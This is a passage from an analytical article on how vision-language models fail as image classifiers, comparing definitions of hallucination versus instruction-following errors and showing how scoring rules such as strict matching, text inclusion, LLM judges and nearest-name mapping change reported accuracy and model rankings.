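| "a dog … with a sign that says walker hound" | African hunting dog | No, "dog" is not listed | Not in the name | Forest and sign, checkable | Extrinsic | Intrinsic if there is no such sign |
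| "The airplane is 8." | airplane | Yes | Not in the name | "8" has no clear meaning here | Extrinsic | Unclear |

The last two columns agree unconditionally only on "Number 4." They also agree on the LENS list if it is read as an inventory. Elsewhere they differ, or their agreement depends on what the photograph shows.

The study is little help with the doubtful rows. Its appendix prints most of these replies under the heading "Hallucinated Outputs", but the same heading covers correct replies, such as "7." for a picture of a 7 and "The object in the image is a deer." for a picture of a deer, so it can't mean that every reply under it is a hallucination.

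### Where the sorting strains

The answer that confuses a frog with an airplane directly contradicts the image, so it is an intrinsic hallucination under the caption definitions. Zhai and colleagues would call it an incorrect prediction, like LLaVA's reading of a 0 as an 8, because ordinary classifiers make the same mistake and they needed terms for what was new. Their usage therefore excludes the most direct way of contradicting a picture from "intrinsic hallucination". "The object is a letter" is harder to classify. It is false of a handwritten 2, and it gives a description instead of naming a class. Depending on the definition, it could be called a plain error, an intrinsic hallucination or an extrinsic one.

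The fish example has the opposite problem, because the reply probably adds nothing. An aquarium is a fish tank, so "a fish in a tank" is roughly what "aquarium fish" means, and Maynez and colleagues exempted paraphrases. Zhai and colleagues called the added details challenging to verify. A person with the photograph could presumably check them, but GPT-3.5, which judged the replies in their test using only the correct label, had no way to check a blue sign or a tree branch. This may be what they meant, but they do not explain the remark.

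The same reply also shows why question 1 asks for the name that the reply gives *as its answer*. A program that searched the fish caption for listed names would find only "tank", which is wrong because the CIFAR-100 class means the military vehicle. In the caption about the African hunting dog, the same search would find "walker hound", which the model presented as writing on a sign. Question 1 therefore has to be answered by a person or program that can understand the sentence.

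The model's answer for the harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider, fits both categories. "Ladybug" is another of the 100 classes in miniImagenet, so the model chose a listed but incorrect name, and it also put that name in a caption. LLaVA's reply to a picture of a truck, "The object in the image is a large airplane", fits both categories for the same reason. Anyone who wants the categories to add up to 100% needs a rule for which one takes priority. The 2023 study did not count its categories, so it did not need such a rule.

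Rawte and colleagues sorted hallucinations into eight categories and report that annotators were confused when two categories fitted the same output. Four annotators labelled 2,000 captions and could assign only one category per sentence. Their agreement was still good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82 on whether a caption contained a hallucination and 0.78 on which kind (1 would be perfect agreement).

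Marking the exact words at fault, as *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* does, removes part of the problem. "Ladybug" could then carry one mark and "tree branch" another, or none. But in the overview's example, some words have a two-thirds probability of belonging to one category and a one-third probability of belonging to another, which suggests that the annotators disagreed about the kind of error even for the same words.

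Question 4 also has a weakness, because its answer depends on the quality of the picture. In a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, a viewer can probably see that a bird is black but may not be able to tell whether it is large if nothing beside it gives the scale. The word "arkansas" on a street sign may be legible in the original photograph but unreadable after software shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. Under the definitions of Ji and colleagues, a claim about the lettering would then change from checkable to extrinsic, even though the model's words stayed the same.

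The result also depends on whether the words "The object in the image is" are set aside before the questions are applied. Setting them aside treats them as harmless, but a stricter sorter could count them as an addition, because the prompt asked for a single object and nothing else. The appendix shows five replies from LLaVA-7b on CIFAR-10, and all five begin with those words. Two of them also add description ("large black bird" and "large airplane"), so two replies contain additions if the opening words are set aside, and all five do if they are counted.

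## Is an extra label or description a false statement or a disobeyed instruction?

Zhai and colleagues called a reply with several labels a hallucination whether or not the labels were true of the image. Among researchers who study hallucination more broadly, some count any departure from the user's instructions as a hallucination, while others reserve the term for false claims and treat disobeyed instructions as a different kind of error.

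*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reproduces an ImageNet photograph of an ox, a barn and a fence. ImageNet has a class for each of them, but the image's only label is "ox". If a user asks for one label and a model replies "ox, barn, fence", the reply disobeys the instruction but contains no false claim.

### Disobedience as a kind of hallucination

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from what the user supplied or contradict themselves. One subtype of faithfulness hallucination, "instruction inconsistency", is output that deviates from what the user asked for.

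Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" The model replies, in English, that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true and counts as a hallucination only because the user wanted a translation. They limit the subtype to unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so a refusal on safety grounds does not count. They included the subtype because people increasingly use language models as assistants, so matching the output to the request matters more.

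This subtype suits classification better than the 2022 definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, because a reply can deviate from a request even though it cannot contradict one. Both "ox, barn, fence" and a caption deviate from a request for one label, and a reader can tell this without looking at the image.

Several later surveys kept the idea. *Large Language Models Hallucination* repeats the subtype, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the user's instructions among the things a faithfulness hallucination can conflict with. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) formally classes a reply to a query q as a faithfulness hallucination when it breaks at least one instruction in I(q), the set of instructions in q. A strict classification prompt contains several instructions, such as to give one name, take it from the list and add no explanation, and breaking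 any of them would meet this condition.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) split the subtype further. The translation example would fall under "task type inconsistency", because the model performed a different task. An extra label would fall under "task requirement inconsistency", which covers the wrong format, length, subject or tone. They attribute this category to a failure to follow instructions, and explicitly not to contradictions in content. But they define hallucination in general as output that appears credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the provided context. A correct class name followed by an accurate but unwanted description meets that definition only if the "context" includes the instruction.

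*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) treats disobeying an instruction as a separate type of hallucination, "instruction hallucination", alongside factual and faithfulness hallucination. Its examples are using the wrong format and ignoring length limits. However, this category plays little part in the paper's measurements. The composite score combines factual accuracy, semantic coherence and the rate of fabrication, none of which measures whether a reply has the requested form.

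The broad definition has a practical advantage for anyone who runs a classifier, because a single hallucination rate would cover every reply that software cannot use, whether it is a wrong label or a list of correct ones.

The disadvantage is that the rate then depends on how strictly the prompt is worded. *HalluClear* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, contrasts two instructions. "Click on the back button on the screen" requires one particular action, whereas "Go back to the previous screen" allows any action that has this result. An agent that returns by another route disobeys only the first instruction. Classification prompts differ in the same way. The reply "The object in the image is an ox" would be acceptable under Zhang and colleagues' looser prompt but a hallucination under Kisel and colleagues' stricter one, even with the same model and picture.

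### Hallucination as a false claim

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, keep the two kinds of error apart. They studied how GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku fail on multiple-choice questions about photographs. After reading through wrong answers, they drew up a list of twelve failure modes. Three of them bear on classification:

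- **Hallucination:** the model asserts the presence of objects, attributes or events that are not in the image.
- **Instruction format:** the model's reasoning is correct, but its final answer does not have the requested format.
- **Recognition:** the model misidentifies the main object, scene or activity, for example by taking a cat for a dog.

Under these categories, "ox, barn, fence" is a format error, calling an airplane a frog is a recognition error, and mentioning a sign in a caption when the image has none is a hallucination.

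The scheme works less well for replies with two faults. Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 assign a failure mode to each wrong answer, and an answer counts as a format error only if its reasoning is correct. If a model misidentifies the ox and also lists three names, the reply belongs under recognition errors, and the broken format goes uncounted. The number of format errors is therefore not a full count of the replies in which a model disobeyed the instruction.

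A more general version of the narrow view comes from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which determines what counts as true, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. The evaluator then breaks the reply y into a set of claims, C(y). A truth function T labels each claim c as true, false or unknown for the input x. The definition is:

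y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

For a classification task, the reference world would be what the picture shows. The answer "Ox, barn, fence" then contains three true claims, so it contains no hallucination. In their discussion of AI agents, Liu and colleagues list instruction-following errors separately from hallucinations and describe them as "Correct beliefs, goal ignored".

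This definition leaves out most of what the 2022 survey called extrinsic hallucination. If a caption adds that the ox belongs to a local farmer, the picture can neither confirm nor refute it, so the claim is unknown rather than false. It would count as a hallucination only if the evaluator had decided in advance to treat anything the picture does not support as false.

The verdict also depends on how the evaluator divides the reply into claims, which Liu and colleagues describe as a design decision. The LENS list for the photograph of a horse is a hallucination if each name is a separate claim, but not if the whole list means "one of these". The narrow definition does not determine which reading is right, but it requires the evaluator to choose one openly.

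The definitions that Bang and colleagues give in *HalluLens* are compatible with either position. Under them, a true extra label is an intrinsic hallucination only if the "input context" includes the instruction. *HalluLens* criticizes the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues for a different reason, that it mixes hallucination with factual error. If a model whose training data ends in 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics, *HalluLens* counts the answer as wrong but not as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data.

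Such disagreement is common in the field. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers on text models from five major conferences, all with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues favour "confident incorrectness", which excludes replies that openly express uncertainty. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

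Their distinction matters for lists of labels, because a model may give two names as a hedge. A reader can see that "perhaps an ox, perhaps a bison" is uncertain, but can't tell whether "ox, bison" means two animals or an uncertain identification of one. Both replies break an instruction to give one name, but only the second could be a confident error.

### How often another label is also true

If only false claims count as hallucinations, it matters how often a second label is true. The best evidence on how often it could be true comes from Kisel and colleagues, who had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet-1k validation images from 625 of the 1,000 classes. The researchers left out most wild animals, which non-experts find hard to tell apart, but kept the dog breeds.

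The annotators had to mark every ImageNet class they could find in a picture, or record that it contained none. Because 1,000 classes are too many to keep in mind, the software showed them a model's 20 best guesses for each image. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators, but they say it prevented many omissions.

| ImageNet classes found in the picture | Images | Share | Images where the original label was among them |
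|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18,071 | 57.8% | 16,177 |
| Several | 11,834 | 37.9% | 10,756 |
| None | 1,345 | 4.3% | 0 |

In 10,756 pictures, about a third of the total, the original label and at least one other were right. For these pictures, a model could add a second name from the class list without making a false claim.

The 37.9% is much higher than the earlier estimate that 15 to 21% of validation images contain several classes. The choice of 625 classes cannot explain the whole difference, because the 11,834 pictures would make up 23.7% of the full set of 50,000 even if every other picture showed only one class. The newer annotators probably marked more objects, perhaps because of the suggestions on their screens. Some pictures may also have several labels because ImageNet's classes overlap, so two names could describe the same object.

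The 1,345 pictures with no listed class create a different problem. If a model is told to choose from the list, any name it chooses from it will be false. An unlisted name or "none of these" could be true but would break the instruction. All four models that Kisel and colleagues tested with the full class list gave answers outside it most often on these pictures.

### An accuracy rule that accepts any correct label

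Kisel and colleagues also needed a way to score a single answer when several could be right. Let L be the set of labels that annotators gave an image. Some pairs of ImageNet classes are indistinguishable in practice, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so the researchers treat them as equivalent. Adding the equivalents of every label in L gives a larger set, L\*. The score for a prediction p is:

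- 1 if p is in L\*, or if L is empty
- 0 otherwise

The accuracy is the average score over all images.

One example image has the original label "sunglasses". The annotators found the classes T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble in it, and L\* contains these three plus "sunglass". EfficientNetV2, a conventional classifier, answered "sunglasses" and scored 1. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL answered "scuba diver" and another model answered "snorkel", so all three scored 0. An answer of "bubble" would be wrong under the original label but right under the new rule.

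This rule is a fairer test of truth than a single label, but it does not separate truth from obedience. The prompt asked for the class that best describes the main object, yet the rule would accept "bubble" even if the bubbles were a minor detail. The rule accepts any one correct label but does not cover replies that give two, so "sunglasses, bubble" would score 0 if software compared the whole string with L\*, although both names are true.

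Its treatment of pictures with no valid label is also generous, since every answer scores 1, even an obviously false one. Kisel and colleagues reason that these pictures have no meaningful label to check an answer against. The pictures contribute 4.3 percentage points to every model's score, which accounts for some of the improvement after relabelling, such as GPT-4o's rise from 76.4% to 82.4%.

### Answers that were wrong only because of the label

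Conti and colleagues approached the same problem without human annotators. They asked 13 vision-language models what type of object was in each image, without giving a list of classes, and scored the answers on ten datasets with one label per image. For example, a model might answer "bed" for a photograph labeled "bedroom" and be marked wrong.

To find such cases, they ran RAM++, a model that lists the concepts it detects in an image, and compared each wrong answer with the resulting tags. They split each answer into parts, converted the parts and tags to text embeddings, and measured the similarity between them. If any part had a similarity above 0.95 to any tag, they assumed the answer was relevant to the image. Between 30% and 60% of the wrong answers passed this test, depending on the model. The share was high even for models with poor overall scores, such as InstructBLIP.

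The figure is a rough estimate and could be too high or too low. A false answer can pass because RAM++ can tag things that are not in the picture. It can also pass because a long answer needs only one matching part, so "a bed beside a piano" could pass in a room without a piano. But a true answer fails if its wording differs too much from the tags or if RAM++ missed the object. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* reports a similar effect using human annotations, where missing labels explain up to 60% of the errors of the models it covers.

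Kisel and colleagues checked hard cases more directly. In 2,972 pictures, annotators had found at least one listed class but rejected the original label. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' new labels on about half of these pictures, and the researchers had people look at them again. For each picture, the annotators saw GPT-4o's answer, SigLIP 2's answer, the original label and the new labels in random order, without being told where each came from.

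They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing labels in 52.6% of the disputed pictures that had one new label, and in 49.5% of those that had several. The other published shares make it possible to separate the two outcomes:

| Outcome of the second look | Pictures with one new label | Pictures with several new labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer replaced the new labels | about 34% | about 6% |
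| GPT-4o's answer joined the new labels | about 19% | about 44% |
| Annotators kept new labels and did not add GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Other changes | about 17% | about 3% |

The second row is the most relevant to extra labels. In pictures where annotators had already found several objects, they often accepted GPT-4o's answer as another true label they had missed. These pictures were unusually difficult, so the rates would not apply to ImageNet as a whole. Seeing a suggestion may also have made the annotators more willing to accept it, even though they didn't know its source.

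In this test, GPT-4o was prompted to return every ImageNet class present in the image, so a second label followed the instruction, though it would have broken a single-label instruction. The reannotation and the tagging analysis examine answers that differ from the label, rather than names that a model adds to it. Together, the three analyses show that another label is often true, but they do not measure how often a model's unrequested extra labels are true.

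### Scoring truth and obedience separately

A reply can be true without following the instruction, or follow it and be false, so one score cannot measure both truth and compliance. The table illustrates the combinations with the ox photograph, assuming that "bison" is also on the class list. Its last two columns apply the definitions of Huang and colleagues, with the image as part of the context, and of Liu, Gangal and colleagues.

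| Reply | True of the image? | One listed name only? | Hallucination if disobedience counts? | Hallucination if only false claims count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ox" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "ox, barn, fence" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "an ox that belongs to a local farmer" | Partly unknown | No | Yes | No |
| "bison" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "bison, barn" | Partly false | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose one model gives several true labels for 20 of 100 pictures, and another gives a single false label for 20. If all their other replies are correct, both have a hallucination rate of 20% under the broad definition. If truth and following the instruction were scored separately, the first model would get 100% for truth and 80% for following the instruction, and the second would get the reverse. The first model may need only a clearer prompt or a restriction on its output. Neither change would correct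 the second model's false labels unless it also helped the model recognise the objects.

Kim and colleagues make a similar argument about text models. They separate errors that rephrasing the question can remove from errors that persist through every rephrasing. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, those meant to correct hallucinations worked far better on the first kind, a difference that a combined error rate would have hidden. The same test could help with classification. If a model lists three names but gives only the right one when the prompt is reworded, it can recognise the object and its difficulty is with the form of the answer.

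*From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (2025) used a simple rule to score disobeyed instructions separately in a text task. Language models had to answer "YES" or "NO" to whether a passage contained a hallucination, and a reply with both words or neither counted as a failure to follow instructions. Llama 3.2 3B failed in this way on 13.67% of the summarization examples, and further training reduced the figure to 3.55%. In image classification, the equivalent failures would be replies with several class names or no listed name. The rule does not penalize a "YES" followed by a paragraph of explanation, so scoring an image classifier would require another check for added description.

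Both scores are necessary, because a model could get perfect obedience by answering "ox" for every picture, or perfect truth by always answering "a photograph". Obedience is much easier to measure, since a program can compare the reply with the class list. To measure truth, someone has to know everything relevant in the picture, and the original ImageNet labels name only one thing in each. The new labels from Kisel and colleagues would help, but they had not been released when the paper appeared.

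## How does the scoring rule change what counts as a failure?

Most tests of vision-language models as classifiers report a single accuracy figure. Researchers calculate it with a scoring rule, which compares each reply with the correct class name and returns a score. The common rules treat extra labels and descriptions so differently that the same set of replies can score 0% under one rule and 100% under another. The choice of rule can also change how the models rank.

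### Comparing strings

Strict matching is the simplest rule:

strict(c, r) = 1 if r is identical to c, and 0 otherwise

Kisel and colleagues used exact string matching for their basic closed-world test, after converting both strings to lower case. Under this rule, a reply that lists several labels or adds a description scores 0, even if it includes the right name. Three of the five CIFAR-10 replies from LLaVA-7b in the 2023 study name the right class, for example "The object in the image is a deer." All five would score 0, so the rule would not distinguish these three from the reply that called an airplane a frog. Zhai and colleagues print one CIFAR-100 label as "aquarium_fish", and a program that did not replace the underscore with a space would reject the answer "aquarium fish".

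Text inclusion is more forgiving:

inclusion(c, r) = 1 if c appears anywhere in r, and 0 otherwise

Under this rule, LLaVA's three correct sentences score 1, and so does "a blue street sign says arkansas on it" for a street sign. The caption "a picture of a fish in a tank" still scores 0 because it does not contain the words "aquarium fish".

Under text inclusion, adding names to a reply can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose a model answers every CIFAR-10 picture with the eight names that LENS gave for the horse. It would score 80%, because the dataset's ten classes have the same number of pictures. A model that always printed all ten names would score 100%. Under strict matching, both would score 0%. Neither model needs any information about the picture, since the prompt supplies the names.

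A model that always lists the same m of the K class names scores m/K. One remedy is to divide the credit by the number of names in the reply. The expected score is then (m/K) × (1/m) = 1/K, regardless of the list's length. This is the same as random guessing, or 10% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues used text inclusion even when the prompt contained the class list, so a model could have scored 100% by copying out the whole list. Their results suggest that this did not always happen. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.0% on a dataset of 196 car models when the prompt contained all the names.

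Text inclusion also causes smaller errors. CIFAR-100 has classes called "man" and "woman", and a program that compares characters instead of whole words would accept "woman" for a picture of a man, because "woman" contains "man". Text inclusion would also count "This is not a horse" as "horse". Conti and colleagues point out that it rejects correct answers too, such as "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog" and "sofa" when the label is "couch".

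Tests of question answering have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that exact matching and a related score that counts shared words often underestimate how well models do. A dataset usually stores one reference answer, though there may be many correct ways to phrase it.

### Asking another model to judge

A judge model can recognise a synonym or detect a "not". The score is 1 if the judge accepts the reply and 0 if it does not, so the scoring rule depends on the judge's instructions and on how the judge behaves in cases the instructions don't cover.

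Zhai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to grade replies, but their prompt had no rule for lists or for broader names, such as "dog" for an African hunting dog. Some of their results suggest that GPT-3.5 often accepted the broader name. They fine-tuned LLaVA on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on miniImagenet. The fine-tuned model mostly answered with CIFAR-10 names, such as "dog" for 94.64% of the French bulldogs and 98.28% of the Tibetan mastiffs. No miniImagenet class has the same name as a CIFAR-10 class, so these replies would all fail strict matching. But GPT-3.5 accepted 17.90% of the smaller model's replies, up from 14.12% before fine-tuning, and 19.68% of the larger model's, most likely because it accepted "dog" for many breeds.

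Conti and colleagues gave their judge, Llama 3.2 3B, more explicit instructions. It had to accept a reply that describes the target or includes its name or a synonym. Taken literally, this means a reply listing all ten CIFAR-10 class names would be correct for every picture. This was less of a problem in their own open-world test, where the models had no list to copy.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a study of chatbots, has a similar rule for long answers. Its judge prompt counts an answer as correct if any part of it agrees with the reference. That is reasonable for chatbots, which may take a paragraph to reach the answer. A judge for single-label classification instead needs to reject replies that offer several classes as the answer, and it needs a rule for replies that name a broader category than the reference label.

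Even with clear instructions, judges make mistakes. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested eleven judge models on short answers to trivia questions, where people almost always agree about what is correct. Nine models answered 400 questions, and the judges compared the answers with reference answers. The researchers measured agreement with human verdicts by Scott's pi:

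π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of answers on which judge and human agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If 90% of the answers are right and a judge accepts every answer, it agrees with the human 90% of the time, but correcting for chance gives a π of about −0.05.

On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, individual people scored 96.2 against the human majority. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, scored 8 points lower, and Llama-3 8B scored 59. Even the best judges gave some models accuracy scores that differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. The judges had particular trouble with under-specified answers such as "dog", and many sometimes rejected an answer that matched a reference word for word.

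Text inclusion scored only 64 for agreement, but it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.99). A crude rule can therefore be good enough for ranking models. This may not hold for closed-world classification, because the trivia prompts contained no list of answers that a model could copy.

Newer judges do better. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol judged four models' answers to factual questions and agreed with human annotators on 90.1 to 93.4% of them. It ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did but scored each one higher, by 1.4 points on average. The gap was largest for its own answers, at 2.0 points, but not by enough to show that it favours them.

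*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) covers deciding whether two names refer to the same thing, a task closer to comparing class names. Agreement with two human raters on 102 pairs rose from a kappa of 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.871 for Claude Opus 4.7. The task was also difficult for the raters, whose combined scores were correctly low for only 82.7% of the pairs that did not match.

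Judges also seem to handle varied wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) collected answers to the same questions under 12 different prompt templates and found that the judge's verdicts were close to the majority vote of human annotators.

A stronger judge is still limited by any reference answers it relies on. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that such judges inherit the gaps in those answers, and that averaging several judges does not help if they all share the same gap. For example, a judge that receives only the label "ox" has no information about a barn in the same picture.

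None of these studies tested judges on replies from image classifiers. Zhai and colleagues did not report comparing GPT-3.5's verdicts with human ones, so the size of the error in their accuracy figures is unknown.

### Measuring similarity

Conti and colleagues also used two graded scores, both based on the cosine similarity between vectors from a text encoder, g:

semantic similarity(c, r) = cos(g(r), g(c))

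concept similarity(c, r) = the highest value of cos(g(p), g(c)) over all parts p of r

Semantic similarity is computed by encoding the whole reply at once, so extra words tend to lower the score even if they are true. A list or a caption loses points but doesn't drop to zero. CaSED, an older system based on CLIP, had the highest semantic similarity overall, which Conti and colleagues attribute to its concise replies.

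For concept similarity, a program splits the reply into parts, and the reply gets the score of the part closest to the correct name. For "A photo of an elephant in the room", that part is presumably "elephant". If the program separates the names in a list correctly, a list that contains the right name gets the maximum score of 1. The eight-name list would then average at least 0.8 on CIFAR-10, and probably more, since "automobile" would earn partial credit when the image shows a truck.

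The choice among these rules can change which model scores best. This happened among the 13 models that Conti and colleagues tested, on two datasets with very narrow classes (car models and aircraft types). The table gives the average scores of three models, with their ranks among the 13 in brackets.

| Model | Text inclusion | Llama judge | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
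| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 (1st) | 60.7 (6th) | 45.1 (1st) | 62.3 (1st) |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 (2nd) | 32.5 (13th) | 36.0 (2nd) | 49.4 (2nd) |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 0.0 (joint last) | 76.7 (1st) | 31.9 (8th) | 32.4 (13th) |

InternVL2 8B comes second under three rules and last under the fourth. LLaVA-OneVision 7B comes first when the judge scores the answers and last, or joint last, under two of the other rules. It probably often gave answers such as "car", which the judge could accept for a particular model of car even though the text is not very similar to the car's full name. The judge may also have been too generous. It had only 3 billion parameters, and Thakur and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama agreed with people much less than a 70-billion-parameter one did.

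Conti and colleagues use such disagreements by combining the judge's verdict with concept similarity. They call an accepted reply "correct and specific" if its concept similarity is above 0.6, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and "correct but generic" if it is lower. They divide rejected replies in the same way into "wrong but specific" and "wrong and generic". The scheme separates "food" from "caprese salad", but it does not detect extra labels or added description, so a list that includes the right name can be rated "correct and specific", the same as a perfect one-word answer.

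### Replacing the reply with the nearest class name

The same encoders can convert any reply into a valid class. Nearest-name mapping compares the reply with all K class names and keeps the closest:

map(r) = the class name k with the highest cos(g(r), g(k))

The score is 1 if map(r), the class assigned to the model's reply r, is a correct class, and 0 otherwise. The mapping resembles how CLIP classifies an image, except that it uses the model's reply in place of the image.

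Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge" for a photograph that annotators had labelled "suspension bridge" and "flagpole". Strict matching rejects this answer, although the Brooklyn Bridge is a suspension bridge. Nearest-name mapping could change it to "suspension bridge". But because it assigns a class to every reply, even "I don't know", the resulting scores don't show how often a model failed to choose from the list.

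Kisel and colleagues applied this rule to closed-world replies that matched no listed name. The accuracy figures below use their corrected labels and the scoring rule that accepts any correct label.

| Model | Accuracy, strict matching | Accuracy after mapping | Replies outside the list | Reported as correctly mapped | Correctly mapped, excluding pictures with no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
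| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.75% | 62.82% | 8,364 | 44.48% | 40.4% (3,148 of 7,792) |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.39% | 74.43% | 3,290 | 38.75% | 32.0% (950 of 2,965) |
| GPT-4o | 81.29% | 82.36% | 1,647 | 33.64% | 23.4% (334 of 1,427) |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.42% | 72.57% | 271 | 30.63% | 20.7% (49 of 237) |

LLaVA-OneVision gained about 10 points and InternVL3.5 gained 0.15, mainly because LLaVA-OneVision had about 30 times as many replies to convert.

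The last column is calculated from the paper's counts for each group of pictures. The published share of "correctly mapped" replies is too high because it includes pictures with no valid label, for which any answer counts as correct. All 325 of Qwen3-VL's out-of-list replies to these pictures therefore count as successful mappings. Excluding these replies lowers its share from 38.75% to about 32%. The accuracy gains do not have this problem because these pictures already counted as correct before the mapping. Qwen3-VL's 950 remaining successful mappings are 3.04% of the 31,250 pictures, which equals its accuracy gain.

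For all four models, most out-of-list replies were still wrong after mapping. Either the model had not recognised the object or the mapping chose the wrong name for a reasonable answer, and the counts do not separate the two.

The choice of encoder also has a large effect. Accuracy for Qwen3-VL's open-world replies ranged from 65.66% to 76.68%, depending on which of three encoders the researchers used and whether they put the names into template sentences such as "a photo of a …". Kisel and colleagues picked the best encoder for each model using its open-world accuracy on the same pictures, which may inflate the results slightly.

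The scoring rule can affect whether models seem to do better with or without the class list in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues scored answers by text inclusion and found that models often did better with the list. Kisel and colleagues mapped each answer to the nearest class name and found that LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL did better without it. They attribute the earlier finding to string matching, although the two studies also tested different models.

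The score for an answer that lists several labels is harder to predict, because the encoder produces one vector for the whole list. The class name closest to that vector could be any label in the list or one outside it. Kisel and colleagues do not report separate results for lists.

Zhai and colleagues had tried a version of this rule in 2023, using CLIP's text encoder, as a check on GPT-3.5. It gave LLaVA-7b 68.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.71% from the judge. The differences are much larger for some of the models that they trained further:

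| Further training of LLaVA-7b | Test set | Judge, before and after | Nearest name, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only, on MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 56.71% → 9.26% | 68.10% → 80.87% |
| Adapter only, on CIFAR-10 | miniImagenet | 14.12% → 30.76% | 28.35% → 24.77% |
| Adapter and language model, on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.53% → 3.06% | 44.87% → 6.06% |

In the first row, training on handwritten digits ruined the model's classification of photographs under the judge's scoring but improved it under the mapping. The reply "The airplane is 8." probably explains much of this. GPT-3.5 marked it wrong because the sentence makes no sense as a classification, while the encoder placed it closest to "airplane". The second row shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because the judge accepted broad names like "dog". Zhai and colleagues concluded that both methods show forgetting, and the third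 row supports them. But the first two rows show that whether a particular model seems to have forgotten anything can depend on the scoring rule.

They recommended neither method. The 80.87% figure is more informative for a user who wants to know whether the model recognised the airplane, while 9.26% is more accurate for one whose software needs a usable label.

### Why multiple-choice tests hide both failures

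Kisel and colleagues say that answers outside the options do not occur in practice in multiple-choice tests, because there are so few options. The model returns only a letter, so lists and descriptions do not appear either, and the test does not show whether the model would avoid them in ordinary use.

It also makes the task much easier. The table shows accuracy on the same 625 ImageNet pictures, one from each of 625 classes, scored against the original labels.

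| Options in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, with random distractors | 99.62% | 99.34% | 99.64% | 99.28% |
| Four, with similar class names | 95.86% | 93.13% | 92.68% | 88.59% |
| Four, with classes that another classifier confuses | 90.66% | 85.80% | 83.72% | 79.93% |
| All 1,000 class names | 74.69% | 64.16% | 63.68% | 42.56% |

With random distractors, the four models score within 0.4 points of each other. If the right answer is a breed of dog and the other options are a crane, a teapot and a volcano, a model only has to notice that the picture contains a dog. GPT-4o is 32 points ahead of LLaVA-OneVision when the models choose from the full list.

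Kisel and colleagues made harder questions by using the errors of EVA-02, a conventional classifier, to find classes that are easy to confuse. This worked better than choosing classes with similar names, because different kinds of objects can have similar names. For example, the names closest to "lens cap" include "swimming cap" and "shower cap". Liu, Xiao and colleagues had earlier reported that similar names lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy by only 2.3 points, but in the newer test similar names lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 6.2 points.

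The last row uses strict matching, so part of the drop comes from replies outside the list, but that part is fairly small. On the larger set of 31,250 pictures, with the original labels, mapping each reply to the nearest name on the list recovered 9.3 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 1.0 for GPT-4o. Both gains are far smaller than the drop when the options increase from four to 1,000.

Multiple-choice tests can also mark a false answer as correct. Annotators had rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 pictures, including 33 that contained no ImageNet class. GPT-4o scored 99.62%, so it missed the original label on only about two of the 625 pictures and must have chosen a label the annotators considered wrong for at least 85 of the 88. The three random distractors were also wrong, so the rejected label was usually the most plausible option.

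Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shortened the class list for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model trailed CLIP by 46 points with 100 classes and by only 6 points with two. But it went from making 7.3 times as many errors as CLIP to making 23.9 times as many. These figures imply that with two classes LLaVA was right about 94% of the time and CLIP about 99.7%, which left little room for a large difference in points.

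### Reporting the failures separately

Five figures, which ignore punctuation and repeated prompt wording, would keep most of this information.

- **Several-label rate:** the share of replies that give more than one class name as the answer.
- **Added-text rate:** the share that contain a description, with or without a class name.
- **Out-of-list rate:** the share whose answer matches no name in the class list.
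- **Strict accuracy:** the share that consist of the right class name and nothing else.
- **Lenient accuracy:** the share that identify the right object in any form, with a credit of 1/m for a list of m names that includes it.

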